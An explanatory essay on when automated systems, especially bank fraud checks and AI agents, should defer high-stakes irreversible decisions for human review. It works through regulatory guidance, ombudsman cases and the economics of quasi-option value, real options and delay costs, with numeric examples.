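# Deferring High-Stakes Automated Decisions: When Waiting for Human Review Helps and When It Adds Volatility

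## What does it mean to defer an automated decision?

To defer an automated decision is to postpone choosing among the final options, usually so that a person can review the case first. Banks do this with suspicious payments. Some researchers want the same kind of pause in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing records or sending money on their own. Deferring can prevent mistakes that would otherwise need repair. But waiting has drawbacks, and one can be volatility, meaning that outcomes vary more widely or swing more than they would have without the delay.

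Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software checks each payment before it leaves. A customer orders a $500,000 transfer to a gold dealer, and the software gives the payment a high fraud score. The software can make a final decision by releasing or blocking the payment, or it can defer the decision by holding the payment until someone on the fraud team has spoken to the customer.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts an automated outcome as a decision only if it follows some evaluation or analysis. Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a payment system that rejects a type of card the business has chosen not to accept is only applying a human's rule, while a lettings platform that weighs a person's payment history and then prevents a lease has made a decision. The fraud score in the example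 also counts as a decision, and it is solely automated as long as no person has a meaningful part in it.

"High stakes" is harder to define. The ICO's test is whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as on their finances, job, health or housing. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applies much the same idea to hiring. Its test is whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision and whether that decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect. Neither test depends only on the amount of money involved. A $500 payment that fails on the day rent is due may matter more to the tenant than a much larger one matters to a company.

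An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo later, or can undo only with enough loss or difficulty to affect the choice. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, but not always impossible. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters' accounts inside the United States. For 2025, the IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* lists 3,574 incidents with losses of about $833 million, of which banks froze $507 million, or 61%. The remaining $326 million or so was not frozen, even though somebody had noticed and reported these cases. An action can also be hard to undo because of what follows it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an early irreversible step in a longer task limits which corrections remain possible afterwards, so the harm from a mistaken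 step includes everything it sets in motion.

### What deferral is not

Deferring a payment leaves the decision open, whereas after a refusal a customer who still wants to pay must start again or go elsewhere. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment firms, distinguishes the two in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), under which delaying a payment gives a bank no new grounds for refusing it.

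Research on AI agents is less consistent in its terms. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, uses "abstention" for refusing, asking a question or withholding an action in some other way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the word only for a pause that blocks the agent's next step without ending the task. For example, if a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent asks which Sarah, how much and why, and continues once it has the answers. The pause need not involve a person, since one limited check by the agent is sometimes enough. In a preliminary trial on 144 scenarios, enforced pauses of this sort stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. They evidently blocked some legitimate actions too, since only 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable.

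Deferring a decision is different from carrying it out slowly. A bank that has decided to make a payment but sends it in an overnight batch has not deferred the decision, because nobody will reconsider it overnight. The FCA makes this distinction for held payments. Once a bank has established that it should pay, it must do so and may not let the permitted delay run out.

A bank might also take a reversible first step, such as sending $1,000 and waiting for the dealer to confirm receipt before it sends the rest. This still commits some money, but only an amount the customer can afford to lose, and it may reveal information that waiting alone never would.

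Finally, the bank could release the money now and have someone check the file tomorrow. That review can improve the rule for the next customer and start a recall, but it cannot keep this customer's money in the account. Similarly, *AgentAbstain* notes that an agent that recognises its mistake late cannot repair an irreversible action by admitting it. The ICO therefore counts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the decision takes effect on the person, while the reviewer can still change the result.

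### The holding state is never neutral

The holding state is what the system and the world around it do while a decision is pending. The FCA's holding state for a delayed payment is about as mild as one could design. The money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer cannot spend it.

Even a mild version has consequences. The gold transfer above is based on a real case, described in *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026) from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman, which settles disputes between banks and their customers. It is unclear from the account whether software or staff first raised the alarm. The customer, Antonio, gave his instructions on a Friday afternoon. The bank was wary of the amount and of gold as an investment, and Antonio had been scammed only a week earlier. The bank did not explain these concerns clearly until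 Monday. He sent the evidence promptly, heard nothing by the next day, and arranged the payment by other means. The exchange rate had moved over the four days, and the gold cost him an extra $5,000. The Ombudsman thought the bank's service was neither prompt nor efficient, but held that the bank had been entitled to be suspicious and did not owe him the $5,000.

A holding state can also affect more than the decision that prompted it. In the Banking Ombudsman's *Customer’s instruction did not release bank from obligation to check crypto-currency payment* (2025), a bank's fraud-detection system stopped a customer's $20,000 payment and blocked his access to internet banking. He put his loss from the missed purchase at $9,000. When a hold has no end date, the person affected can hardly tell it from a refusal. Place (2026), in *Frozen or stolen?*, reports an extreme case from San Diego. Kyle Horn,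 who owns a precious-metals business, says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it and that the business nearly failed. Eighteen months later he was suing to get the money back. This is only one side of the lawsuit.

So the holding state also has to be designed. India's central bank has proposed a fairly narrow one. Banks could immediately hold the amounts linked to a suspected fraud, and customers would have 20 days to explain the transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports on a US bill that would permit extended holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers.

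The ICO gives an automated freeze on a bank account as an example of something that can be a significant decision in its own right. If so, a program that freezes an account and passes the file to a person has already made one important choice and handed over another. The same is true of a driverless taxi that stops in the road to await instructions, because the traffic behind it has to wait too.

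### Expected value, variance and volatility

Expected value and variance help describe how waiting affects outcomes. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. It is the average of their squared distances from the expected value, using the same weights. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which expresses the spread in dollars rather than squared dollars.

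Suppose the price of the gold is equally likely to rise or fall by $5,000 while the bank holds the $500,000. The expected change is zero. Both outcomes are $5,000 away from zero, so the standard deviation is $5,000 and the variance is 25 million squared dollars. The wait costs the customer nothing on average, but it makes the price uncertain. A flat $100 fee for the fraud check would lower the expected value without adding variance.

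Releasing the money at once is also risky. If there is a 1% chance that the payment is a scam and the whole sum is lost, the expected loss is $5,000 and the standard deviation is nearly $50,000. If we assume, generously, that a review would always catch the scam, holding the payment replaces that standard deviation with one of about $5,000. The two standard deviations are equal when the chance of a scam is roughly one in 10,000. For safer payments, the hold makes the customer's result more volatile. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that whether delay "adds volatility" depends on the outcome being measured and the risk that the delay replaces.

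The word also covers three different things, which need separate treatment.

One effect of deferring a decision is that whoever is waiting is exposed to chance changes in prices, exchange rates and people's circumstances. The rate moved against Antonio while he waited, although it could as well have moved in his favour. If daily price movements are independent and of similar size, their variances add up, so a four-day hold has four times the variance of a one-day hold and twice the standard deviation.

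Late correction can also cause swings. *Information Latency* (2026) models someone who must act now on old information. A person with a shorter lag could always ignore the newer facts and do what a person with a longer lag would do, so fresher information never makes the best available choice worse in expectation. That result covers a single choice. Swings occur only when the late correction also changes what it is meant to correct. For example, a bank might tighten its fraud filter because of last week's scams. By the time the stricter filter is running, the scams have stopped and the bank is mostly holding honest payments. Customers complain, the bank loosens the filter, and the next wave of scams gets through. Each adjustment was a reasonable response to conditions a week earlier. Fraud teams do work with such lags, because they often learn only later whether a payment was fraudulent.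 *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) warns that evaluating a model as if those findings arrived instantly can understate a bank's exposure when the queues for analysis are finite.

The last is the surge, which happens when a system holds many decisions and then releases them together. Suppose a bank normally sends 600 payments an hour to one exchange, holds all of them for three hours after an alert, and then releases the backlog at once. The day's total is unchanged, but the exchange receives nothing for three hours and then 1,800 payments in a burst, on top of the usual flow. Holds on unrelated customers at unrelated times would largely average out, unlike holds triggered by a single alert or software update. The volatility is in the flow through the whole system, and each customer may see only an ordinary delay.

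### What a delay can preserve and what it can cost

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, describe a trade-off between information that improves and opportunities that expire. In one of their test problems, a buyer can order stock from a cheap supplier early in the week or wait for a better demand forecast, when only a more expensive supplier is still taking orders. They note that waiting is neither right nor wrong in general. The choice depends on how the value of better information compares with the value of the opportunities lost by waiting.

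A delay can preserve:

- Information that has yet to arrive. The bank can ring the customer, or ask the police or the receiving bank. It may still learn nothing useful: in another case from the Banking Ombudsman, a bank rang a customer several days after he had ordered a transfer worth AUD$300,000, confirmed the details with him, and released the money to a scammer.
- Alternatives. As long as the money is in the account, the bank can still either pay or refuse, provided the customer does not send it by another route in the meantime, as Antonio did.
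- Human authority over the result. Some steps call for a person's approval even when the facts are clear, because they bind someone or commit their money. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat missing approval as a reason to pause in its own right, separate from missing information.

It can cost:

- Whatever the same action would have gained by coming sooner, such as interest, a better price or a late fee avoided.
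- Opportunities that close for good during the wait.
- Harm from the holding state itself, such as a business that cannot reach its cash.
- Reviewers' time, and with it the time of everyone else in the queue. The customer with the stopped crypto payment rang the fraud team within about ten minutes of its message, heard that the wait was 40 minutes, and gave up twice.
- The fit between the answer and the situation, if things have changed by the time the answer comes.

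The gains and losses from waiting may not fall on the same people. A UK bank that delays a suspicious payment owes its customer the interest and charges that result directly, but not the profit from a missed investment. The wait cost Antonio $5,000, and his bank offered him $1,500 in all. An institution that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to find waiting cheaper than its customers do.

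## What is waiting worth when a decision cannot be undone?

A bank can release a held payment tomorrow, but it may never recover one it has already sent. Environmental economists studied the same imbalance in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to build on wild land. They found a way to calculate how much the chance of soon learning more should count against building now, and it applies even to people who do not mind risk.

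### Choosing before or after the facts arrive

In a simple cost-benefit analysis, analysts replace every uncertain amount with its expected value and recommend the project if the total is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, begin with a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of chance as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts this way will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

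Planners can use what they learn later, and it is a mistake to assume they never will. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may or may not contain valuable genetic information. A government that has waited to find out will keep the forest if the information is there, for a total benefit of 320 rather than the 140 from clearing it. If the information is missing, the government will clear the land, for 140 rather than the 60 from keeping the forest. Committing today to either clearing the forest or keeping it forever would be wrong in one of the two cases.

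Arrow and Fisher call the missing amount quasi-option value, which is the gain from making the later choice after information arrives instead of fixing it today. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, according to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993). The older value depends on people's dislike of risk, whereas quasi-option value requires only an uncertain outcome, an irreversible action, and a prospect of learning something before the later choice.

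### A contract that nobody can cancel

Suppose a company's purchasing software is about to sign a contract that neither side can cancel. The contract will gain the company $100,000 with probability 0.6 and lose it $80,000 with probability 0.4. The software could instead hold the contract for one period while an experienced buyer finds out for certain whether it will make or lose money. Gains and losses that come after the wait are worth 0.9 times what they would be worth now. If the company never signs, it neither gains nor loses anything.

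| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 | 28 |
| Wait, then sign only if the contract is good | 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) | 54 |
| Decide today to sign after the wait, whatever the check shows | 0.9 × 28 | 25.2 |
| Never sign | 0 | 0 |

The value of waiting is the expected value of deciding after the check minus that of the best action now, which is 54 − 28 = 26. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to a company that is going to postpone anyway, which is 54 − 25.2 = 28.8. It is 2.8 higher because it leaves out the delay loss, which is what the company loses by taking the same action later instead of now.

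Economists have often confused the two figures. Quasi-option value cannot be negative, since a person who learns something is always free to ignore it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that it might be. They think he had actually calculated the net gain from waiting, which can be negative. Suppose a bad contract would lose the company only 10 instead of 80. Signing now is then worth 56 and waiting is still worth 54. The quasi-option value is 3.6, but the delay loss is 5.6, so the company should sign now. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point about projects in general, arguing that irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead but that the reduced benefits may still exceed the costs.

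A decision-maker can also make the opposite mistake and sign too early. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that an action is worth taking now only if its expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is what the right to act later would be worth even if nobody learned anything. In the contract example, the simple option value is 25.2, and the two option values add up to the 54 in the table. If a bad contract would lose 75, signing now is worth 30 and the quasi-option value is 27. Someone who compared only these two figures would sign, although waiting is worth 54.

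Traeger contrasts this with the option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, two economists who popularised the theory of investment under uncertainty. Their measure is the best that someone can do when free to wait and learn, minus the best they can do when the choice is now or never. Here it is 54 − 28 = 26, the same as the value of waiting. When waiting is the worse choice, their measure is zero rather than negative, because nobody has to use an option. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise separates quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information is also 26 here, because a company that expected to learn nothing would sign today for 28 instead of postponing for 25.2.

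Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a kind of tax that corrects a careless analysis. An analyst who forgets the check compares 28 for signing now with 25.2 for postponing, and signs. If the analyst first subtracts 28.8 from the value of signing now, postponing correctly has the higher value. But an analyst who has already calculated the value of postponing with the check as 54 should not add 28.8 to it, because that would count the benefit of the check twice.

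### How far should benefits exceed costs?

In the contract example, waiting one period resolves all the uncertainty. Investors often face a longer version of the problem, in which a project's value keeps changing and the uncertainty is never fully resolved. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) starts with a hypothetical plan to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology, but the government could reverse a decision to defer building at any time. McDonald and Siegel conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain positive amount, which they calculate.

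They treat the right to build as a financial option, similar to a right to buy a share at a fixed price with no expiry date. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) later developed this "real options" approach at book length. Let I be the fixed cost of the project, V the present value of its benefits, which moves up and down at random, and r the interest rate. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of V's percentage changes over a year. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of V. The investor gives up this income by waiting.

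The investor chooses a threshold C and invests the first time V reaches it. The payoff is then C − I, but it arrives at an unknown date, so the investor has to discount it. The expected discount factor is (V/C)^b, where V is today's value and b is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

The number b describes how costly it is to hold out for more. Raising the threshold by 1% lowers the expected discount factor by about b%. The investor wants to make (C − I) × (V/C)^b as large as possible, and at the best threshold a slightly higher C adds exactly as much to the payoff as it takes away through delay. That condition is C = b(C − I). Rearranging it gives the best threshold, V*:

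V* = I × b/(b − 1).

Suppose interest and payout are both 4% a year, so the middle term of the equation disappears. With volatility of 20%, b(b − 1) equals 2, so b is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With volatility of 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. Volatility of 20% is ordinary, since McDonald and Siegel use that figure for the yearly return on the stock market. In either case, the investor should still wait if the project is worth one and a half times its cost, even though it easily passes the usual test.

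Investing uses up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck explain the gap by counting the lost value of that option as part of the cost of investing. When the threshold is 2I, half covers the project's cost I and half covers the lost option. With volatility at 20%, the option to invest is worth about 25 cents per dollar of cost even when the project is worth exactly what it costs.

These multiples assume that the opportunity lasts for ever and that V has no tendency to fall. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose expected benefits shrink by 25% a year, with the interest rate and the yearly variance both at 0.02. Its threshold is only 1.04 times the cost. The threshold is also lower if the opportunity might suddenly vanish, perhaps because a rival takes it. An investor who waits for a high threshold may never reach it. When V has no trend, a project that starts out worth its cost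 has only an even chance of ever being worth twice as much.

A bank's hold on a payment is more like the one-period example than the canal, because one phone call may settle the matter. A fraud team therefore shouldn't be told to release only payments whose benefits are double their costs. But the reason for requiring a gap between benefits and costs still applies. An action nobody can undo removes later choices, so its benefits must cover the value of those choices as well as its direct costs.

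There is some evidence that people wait in this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the investments of Canadian copper mines with the copper price at which the theory predicts they would invest, and finds a good fit for both the timing and the size of the projects. In a laboratory study, *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects who expected more information before a later choice took initial positions that were easier to reverse, as Henry's result predicts.

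Public agencies have been less consistent about counting the value of waiting. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argues that the US Department of the Interior left it out of its otherwise sophisticated analyses of offshore oil leases. The department treated each sale as now or never, which Livermore says leads to drilling too early.

The size of the omission varies widely from case to case. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly wanted for deciding now, instead of a year later with more information, was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. The sample was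 small and the questions were hypothetical, so the percentage may not generalize beyond that lake.

### The bad news principle

Volatility makes waiting more attractive because waiting lets a company avoid the larger loss. If the contract's payoffs widen to a gain of 150 and a loss of 155, with the same probabilities, signing now is still worth 28. Waiting is now worth 81 (0.9 × 0.6 × 150), so the value of waiting roughly doubles, from 26 to 53. The larger gain does not explain this increase, because a company that signs at once would also receive it, and sooner.

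Waiting costs the company a tenth of the gain if the contract is good and saves it the whole loss if the contract is bad. When the payoffs widen, the expected cost of waiting rises from 6 to 9, while the expected saving rises from 32 to 62. The larger loss therefore adds 30 to the value of waiting, and the larger gain subtracts 3.

Bernanke (1983), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule, which economists call the bad news principle. For a given current return, the willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. An earlier version, Bernanke (1980), explains that committing to an irreversible project is worthwhile only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For the original contract, delay costs 2.8. The chance of a mistake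 is 0.4 and its size is 80, which makes 32, or 28.8 after discounting, the same quasi-option value as before.

In Bernanke's model, good news has no effect on whether to wait, because delay raises building costs by the same amount however well the project turns out. In the contract example, good news counts slightly against waiting, because discounting takes a share of the delayed gain.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the principle also holds for projects that earn profits year after year. An investor who enters a market now and one who waits for good news will both earn the profits that follow the news. The only differences are that the early entrant also earns the profits before the news, and the one who waits pays the entry cost later or possibly never. As a result, a price ceiling that takes effect only when business is very good doesn't change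 the investor's threshold for entering, even though it makes the project less valuable.

The principle implies that deferring a decision for review is worthwhile mainly because the review can stop bad cases. Confirming that a payment is good gains nothing, because the system would have released it anyway. A review rule based on the total amount at stake can therefore go wrong, because two payments of the same size may deserve different treatment if a bank could recover only one of them after a mistake.

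Bernanke was mainly interested in booms and slumps. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build equipment that uses a lot of energy or equipment that saves it, and either choice could turn out to be a mistake, depending on whether the cartel lasts. They may build neither for a while, even though in every period building looks better than leaving the money idle. Investment collapses, then recovers when it becomes clear whether the cartel will last. Each investor is sensible to wait, but because they are all waiting for the same news, total investment swings more than it would if they could undo their choices.

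### When volatility counts against waiting

Wider swings make an option more valuable because the investor who holds it can walk away from bad outcomes. Someone who has to accept whatever happens during a wait lacks that protection. Antonio, the New Zealand customer whose gold transfer the bank delayed, could not decline the exchange rate that resulted from the delay.

Suppose that the supplier must keep goods in reserve while the company checks its contract, and that the goods' market value has no trend but moves with a variance of 400 a day. That is a standard deviation of 20, or $20,000, each day. Over five days of independent movements, the variance adds up to 2,000. A common approximation for what a risk-averse person would pay to be rid of such exposure is

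½ × risk aversion × variance per day × number of days.

Risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes variance, and zero means they do not mind it. If the supplier's risk aversion is 0.01, the five-day wait costs the supplier ½ × 0.01 × 400 × 5, or 10. Subtracting this from the company's gain of 26 leaves a combined gain of 16. The supplier's cost grows by 2 each day, so a 13-day check would cancel the company's entire gain, even if nothing else got worse in the meantime.

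It matters that different parties bear the two risks. If the company were as risk-averse as the supplier, it would also have to subtract a charge for the risk of signing unchecked. That gamble has a variance of 7,776, so the charge is about 39, which is more than the 28 that signing is worth on average. The company would then rather not sign at all than sign without a check. Waiting is also risky, because the result will be either 90 or nothing, but the charge for that risk is only about 10. Risk aversion can therefore be a reason to wait or a reason to hurry, depending on whether acting or waiting is riskier.

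McDonald and Siegel find a similar reversal. In their basic model, which assumes that investors are neutral about risk, more variance always makes the option to invest more valuable. But if investors dislike risk and the project tends to do badly when the market does, more variance also raises the return they demand. If the link to the market is strong enough, the option loses value. They credit another exception to the economists Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz. If a project ends as soon as its value falls to some floor, and it is already close to that floor, more variance can make the option less valuable because it is likely to end the project.

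### Waiting without learning

Most of the 54 in the contract example comes from the assumption that the check is perfect. If the check revealed nothing, the company would still sign after the wait and get 25.2, which is 2.8 less than if it had signed immediately. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve anybody's ignorance. Bernanke adds that uncertainty affects the decision to invest only if it is likely to shrink soon. Irreversibility and an uncertain result are therefore a poor argument for deferral on their own.

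Real reviews fall between these extremes. Suppose the buyer judges the contract correctly 80% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Following the buyer's verdict is then worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 80), or about 37.4. The value of waiting falls from 26 to 9.4, a loss of almost two-thirds. If the buyer is right less than about 69% of the time, the company does better to sign at once. Below about 65%, it should ignore the buyer's verdict, because even a rejected contract would be worth signing on average.

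A review has value only if some possible answer would change what the company does. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time does know something, but the contract starts out as a good bet, and that reviewer's warning is too weak to turn it into a bad one. A reviewer may also know something besides facts about the contract, such as what the company would actually prefer.

Learning more may also require somebody to act. Fisher and Hanemann call it "independent learning" when people can get the information without taking the irreversible step, and "dependent learning" when they can get it only by taking that step. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. In such cases the possibility of learning is a reason to do something now, but they add that it is rarely a reason to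 do everything now, since a few wells may reveal almost as much as full development. The customer who sends a gold dealer $1,000 before sending the rest is using the same idea.

They also think that people assume dependent learning too readily. The usual unknown for planners is the value of a forest or a species, which biologists can study without cutting anything down. That research costs money, and like a fraud team's phone calls, it is not worth paying for if it costs more than the expected improvement in the decision.

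### Inaction can be irreversible too

In the contract example, the company can always sign later for nine-tenths of the original gain. Other opportunities lose more of their value during a wait. If an event during the wait permanently cut the gain from a good contract from 100 to less than about 52, waiting would be worth less than the 28 from signing now.

Climate policy is the standard case. The OECD chapter reports a common argument that governments should postpone emissions controls because the science is improving quickly. Controls require equipment that may have no other use, so the money spent on it can't be recovered if warming turns out to be less harmful than people feared. But warming continues while governments wait, and some of the damage may be permanent. Because both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences, the decision depends on how much damage accumulates during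 the delay, how much of the spending would be wasted, and how soon the science will improve.

Quasi-option value therefore belongs to whichever choice keeps more options open, and that choice may be to act. A government that restricts pollution today can relax the restriction if the damage proves slight, although it cannot recover what polluters have already spent. It could not restore an ecosystem that collapsed because it had allowed the pollution. Acting early may be the more reversible course when the costs of control are mostly running costs.

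The precautionary principle expresses a similar concern in law. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) argue that the existing theory of risk management gave decision-makers poor guidance for such situations, when damage outlasts its cause and information about it keeps arriving. The principle gives no way to decide how much precaution to take while the evidence is still coming in.

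Henry's result is a strong presumption for a yes-or-no decision with a fixed cost, but it is weaker when the decision is about how much, such as how much pollution to allow. Hanemann notes that some results for all-or-nothing decisions need changing when a government can develop part of a site. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours flexible choices more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less consumption in one period in exchange for more in another.

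Deciding whether to hold a payment is usually close to the yes-or-no case, and holding is usually the option that can be undone, though that can change with time. Kyle Horn says losing his account nearly ruined his precious-metals business. If it had, the bank could still have returned the money, but it could not have restored the business.

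## When should a system act now rather than wait for review?

In the contract example, waiting one period cost the company a tenth of the contract's value. The harm from real delays varies much more. An hour's delay may make no difference with a suspicious invoice, but it can kill a patient who is bleeding internally. A rule for a single case therefore has to start with how much harm delay would do in that case.

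### The cost of acting later

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, call this amount the expected cost of delayed action. It is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action at some later time t. The value of taking action A at time t is

the sum, over every possible state of the world H, of p(H) × u(A, H, t).

For a patient, H might be a diagnosis. Then p(H) is its probability given the current evidence, and u(A, H, t) is how good the outcome would be if doctors took action A at time t and the diagnosis were true. Both halves of the subtraction use the same probabilities, so the measure leaves out anything people might learn during the wait and counts only the loss from the delay itself, which is 2.8 for the contract. This can be smaller than the delay loss on a particular action, because the best action may change as time passes.

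Horvitz and Seiver used the measure in an experimental system to help paramedics decide which accident victims to move first. In one of their cases, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely has a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But there is a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, which makes speed very important. If an hour's delay would cut the chance of surviving such a bleed from 80% to 50% and change nothing otherwise, the expected loss from the delay is 0.1 × 30, or 3 percentage points of survival. A system that considered only the most likely diagnosis would estimate the loss at about zero.

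Some losses grow steadily with time, while others are negligible until a deadline, which may be uncertain. If a loss does not grow at a constant rate, the added loss from waiting another hour also depends on how long the problem has already lasted, which is often unknown. For example, a bank that discovers a thief in a customer's account may not know when the thief got in.

The harm from waiting also depends on the holding state, which Horvitz and Seiver call the "default state of control". Paramedics can improve it by treating the patient at the roadside, but this delays the journey to hospital. If ten minutes of treatment does as much good as shortening the bleed by 15 minutes, the patient gains five minutes overall. If it does only as much good as shortening the bleed by five minutes, the paramedics should drive straight to hospital.

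The calculation so far assumes that whoever acts later will take the best action. Horvitz and Seiver add a second measure, the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis, which replaces the best later action with a weighted average of the actions people are likely to take. It can therefore never be lower than the first measure. The second measure suits deferred decisions better because reviewers make mistakes.

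A computer can apply the same reasoning to its own deliberation. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, a medical program that repeatedly estimates whether further calculation is worth the delay. In a case that might have been a life-threatening breathing problem, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against a dangerous treatment. When the researchers made the same case less urgent, it continued for 40 seconds, by which time it had proved that more calculation could not change its recommendation. A complete calculation would have given the same answer in the urgent case, but the researchers warn that this does not always happen.

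### Decisions that mature

The expected cost of delayed action is calculated with the evidence held fixed as time passes. Liu and colleagues, whose stock-ordering problem appeared earlier, study decisions in which the evidence also improves. They call a decision process "maturing" if each new stage brings better information and permanently removes at least one option. Options that disappear at the end of the current stage are "expiring", and those that remain are "persistent".

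For the persistent options, Liu and colleagues compare three values:

- Acting now: the value of choosing the best persistent option and carrying it out immediately.
- Choosing now but acting later: the value of fixing the choice today and carrying it out in the next stage.
- Choosing after the news: the value of waiting for the next stage's information and then choosing.

In the contract example, these are 28, 25.2 and 54. The information gain, also called the quasi-option value, is the third value minus the second. For the delay loss, Liu and colleagues use an upper limit on what any persistent option would lose by happening later. Waiting then beats acting now by at least the information gain minus the delay loss.

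Their main theorem is that if the information gain is at least as large as the delay loss, the system can safely leave all the persistent options until later. For now, it only has to decide whether to take one of the expiring options or let them all lapse. A shop whose cheap supplier stops taking orders tonight must decide about that supplier today, and may well decide to order nothing.

Waiting can still be better than acting now when the information gain is smaller than the delay loss. This is because the delay loss is based on the option that loses the most value from waiting, even if nobody would choose that option. Suppose one option is worth 50 now and 49 later, another is worth 20 now and 5 later, and choosing after the news is worth 55. The information gain is 55 − 49 = 6, while the delay loss is 15 because of the second option. Yet waiting is worth 55 and acting now is worth 50.

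In such cases the system has to compare each persistent option with the best expiring one, where letting the stage end counts as an expiring option. Under the theorem, a system that waits when it should have acted still loses at most the delay loss minus the information gain. Liu and colleagues also warn against assuming that the delay loss is zero when there is no fee for waiting, since a delay can still use up resources or close off later opportunities.

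They tested the idea on their stock-ordering problem by simulating a shop that orders for 13 weeks. The regular supplier charges 1.0 a unit and takes orders only on Mondays. The flexible supplier charges 1.5 and takes orders on Mondays and Thursdays. The forecast identifies the right level of demand 58% of the time on Mondays and 80% of the time on Thursdays. Waiting until Thursday to order from the flexible supplier doesn't raise the price or delay delivery, since all goods arrive the following Monday.

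Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the same learning program, one that could place flexible orders on either day and one that had to wait until Thursday to place them. The version that had to wait earned 132.5 more on average (95% confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0), or nearly 6%. When the shop reviewed its orders every day, with forecasts improving and some supply expiring each day, the gain was 214.6 (95.8 to 350.6).

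These gains show that a program learns more easily when a rule removes early orders it doesn't need to place. They don't measure the value of waiting, because the unrestricted program was also free to wait and could in principle have done just as well. In a separate comparison that comes closer to measuring the value of the information, adding the better Thursday forecast raised earnings by 286.1 for the unrestricted program and by 354.5 for the one that had to wait.

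Liu and colleagues then made waiting costly by adding a surcharge to late flexible orders and reducing the regular supplier's capacity. They calculated the exact best decisions for the final week from 12 different starting positions. Leaving all flexible orders until Thursday was still optimal when the surcharge was below about 0.54 a unit, a little over a third of the flexible supplier's basic price. Above that, a shop with no stock and a medium or high forecast should order some flexible units early. At a surcharge of 1, early orders were optimal in six of the 12 positions.

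With a surcharge of 1, always waiting was no longer the best policy, but over the full 13 weeks a trained program that always waited still earned 209.9 more than the unrestricted one. It clearly fell behind only when the surcharge reached 3. A rule to always wait can evidently help a poor decision-maker even when it forbids some of the best decisions.

The paper also includes a case from a real business that manages cash across 27 accounts and makes decisions every hour. In a test on 94 past business days, the new method would have increased daily net income by an average of 8.25% over the existing process (approximate interval 3.80% to 12.70%). Six of the paper's seven authors work for Ant International, a payments company, and the case appears to come from its operations. The records are confidential, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the result.

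### When to hand a case to a person

The shop's forecast arrives on Thursday without anyone requesting it. A reviewer's verdict costs money and may be wrong, so deciding whether to seek one requires a slightly different rule.

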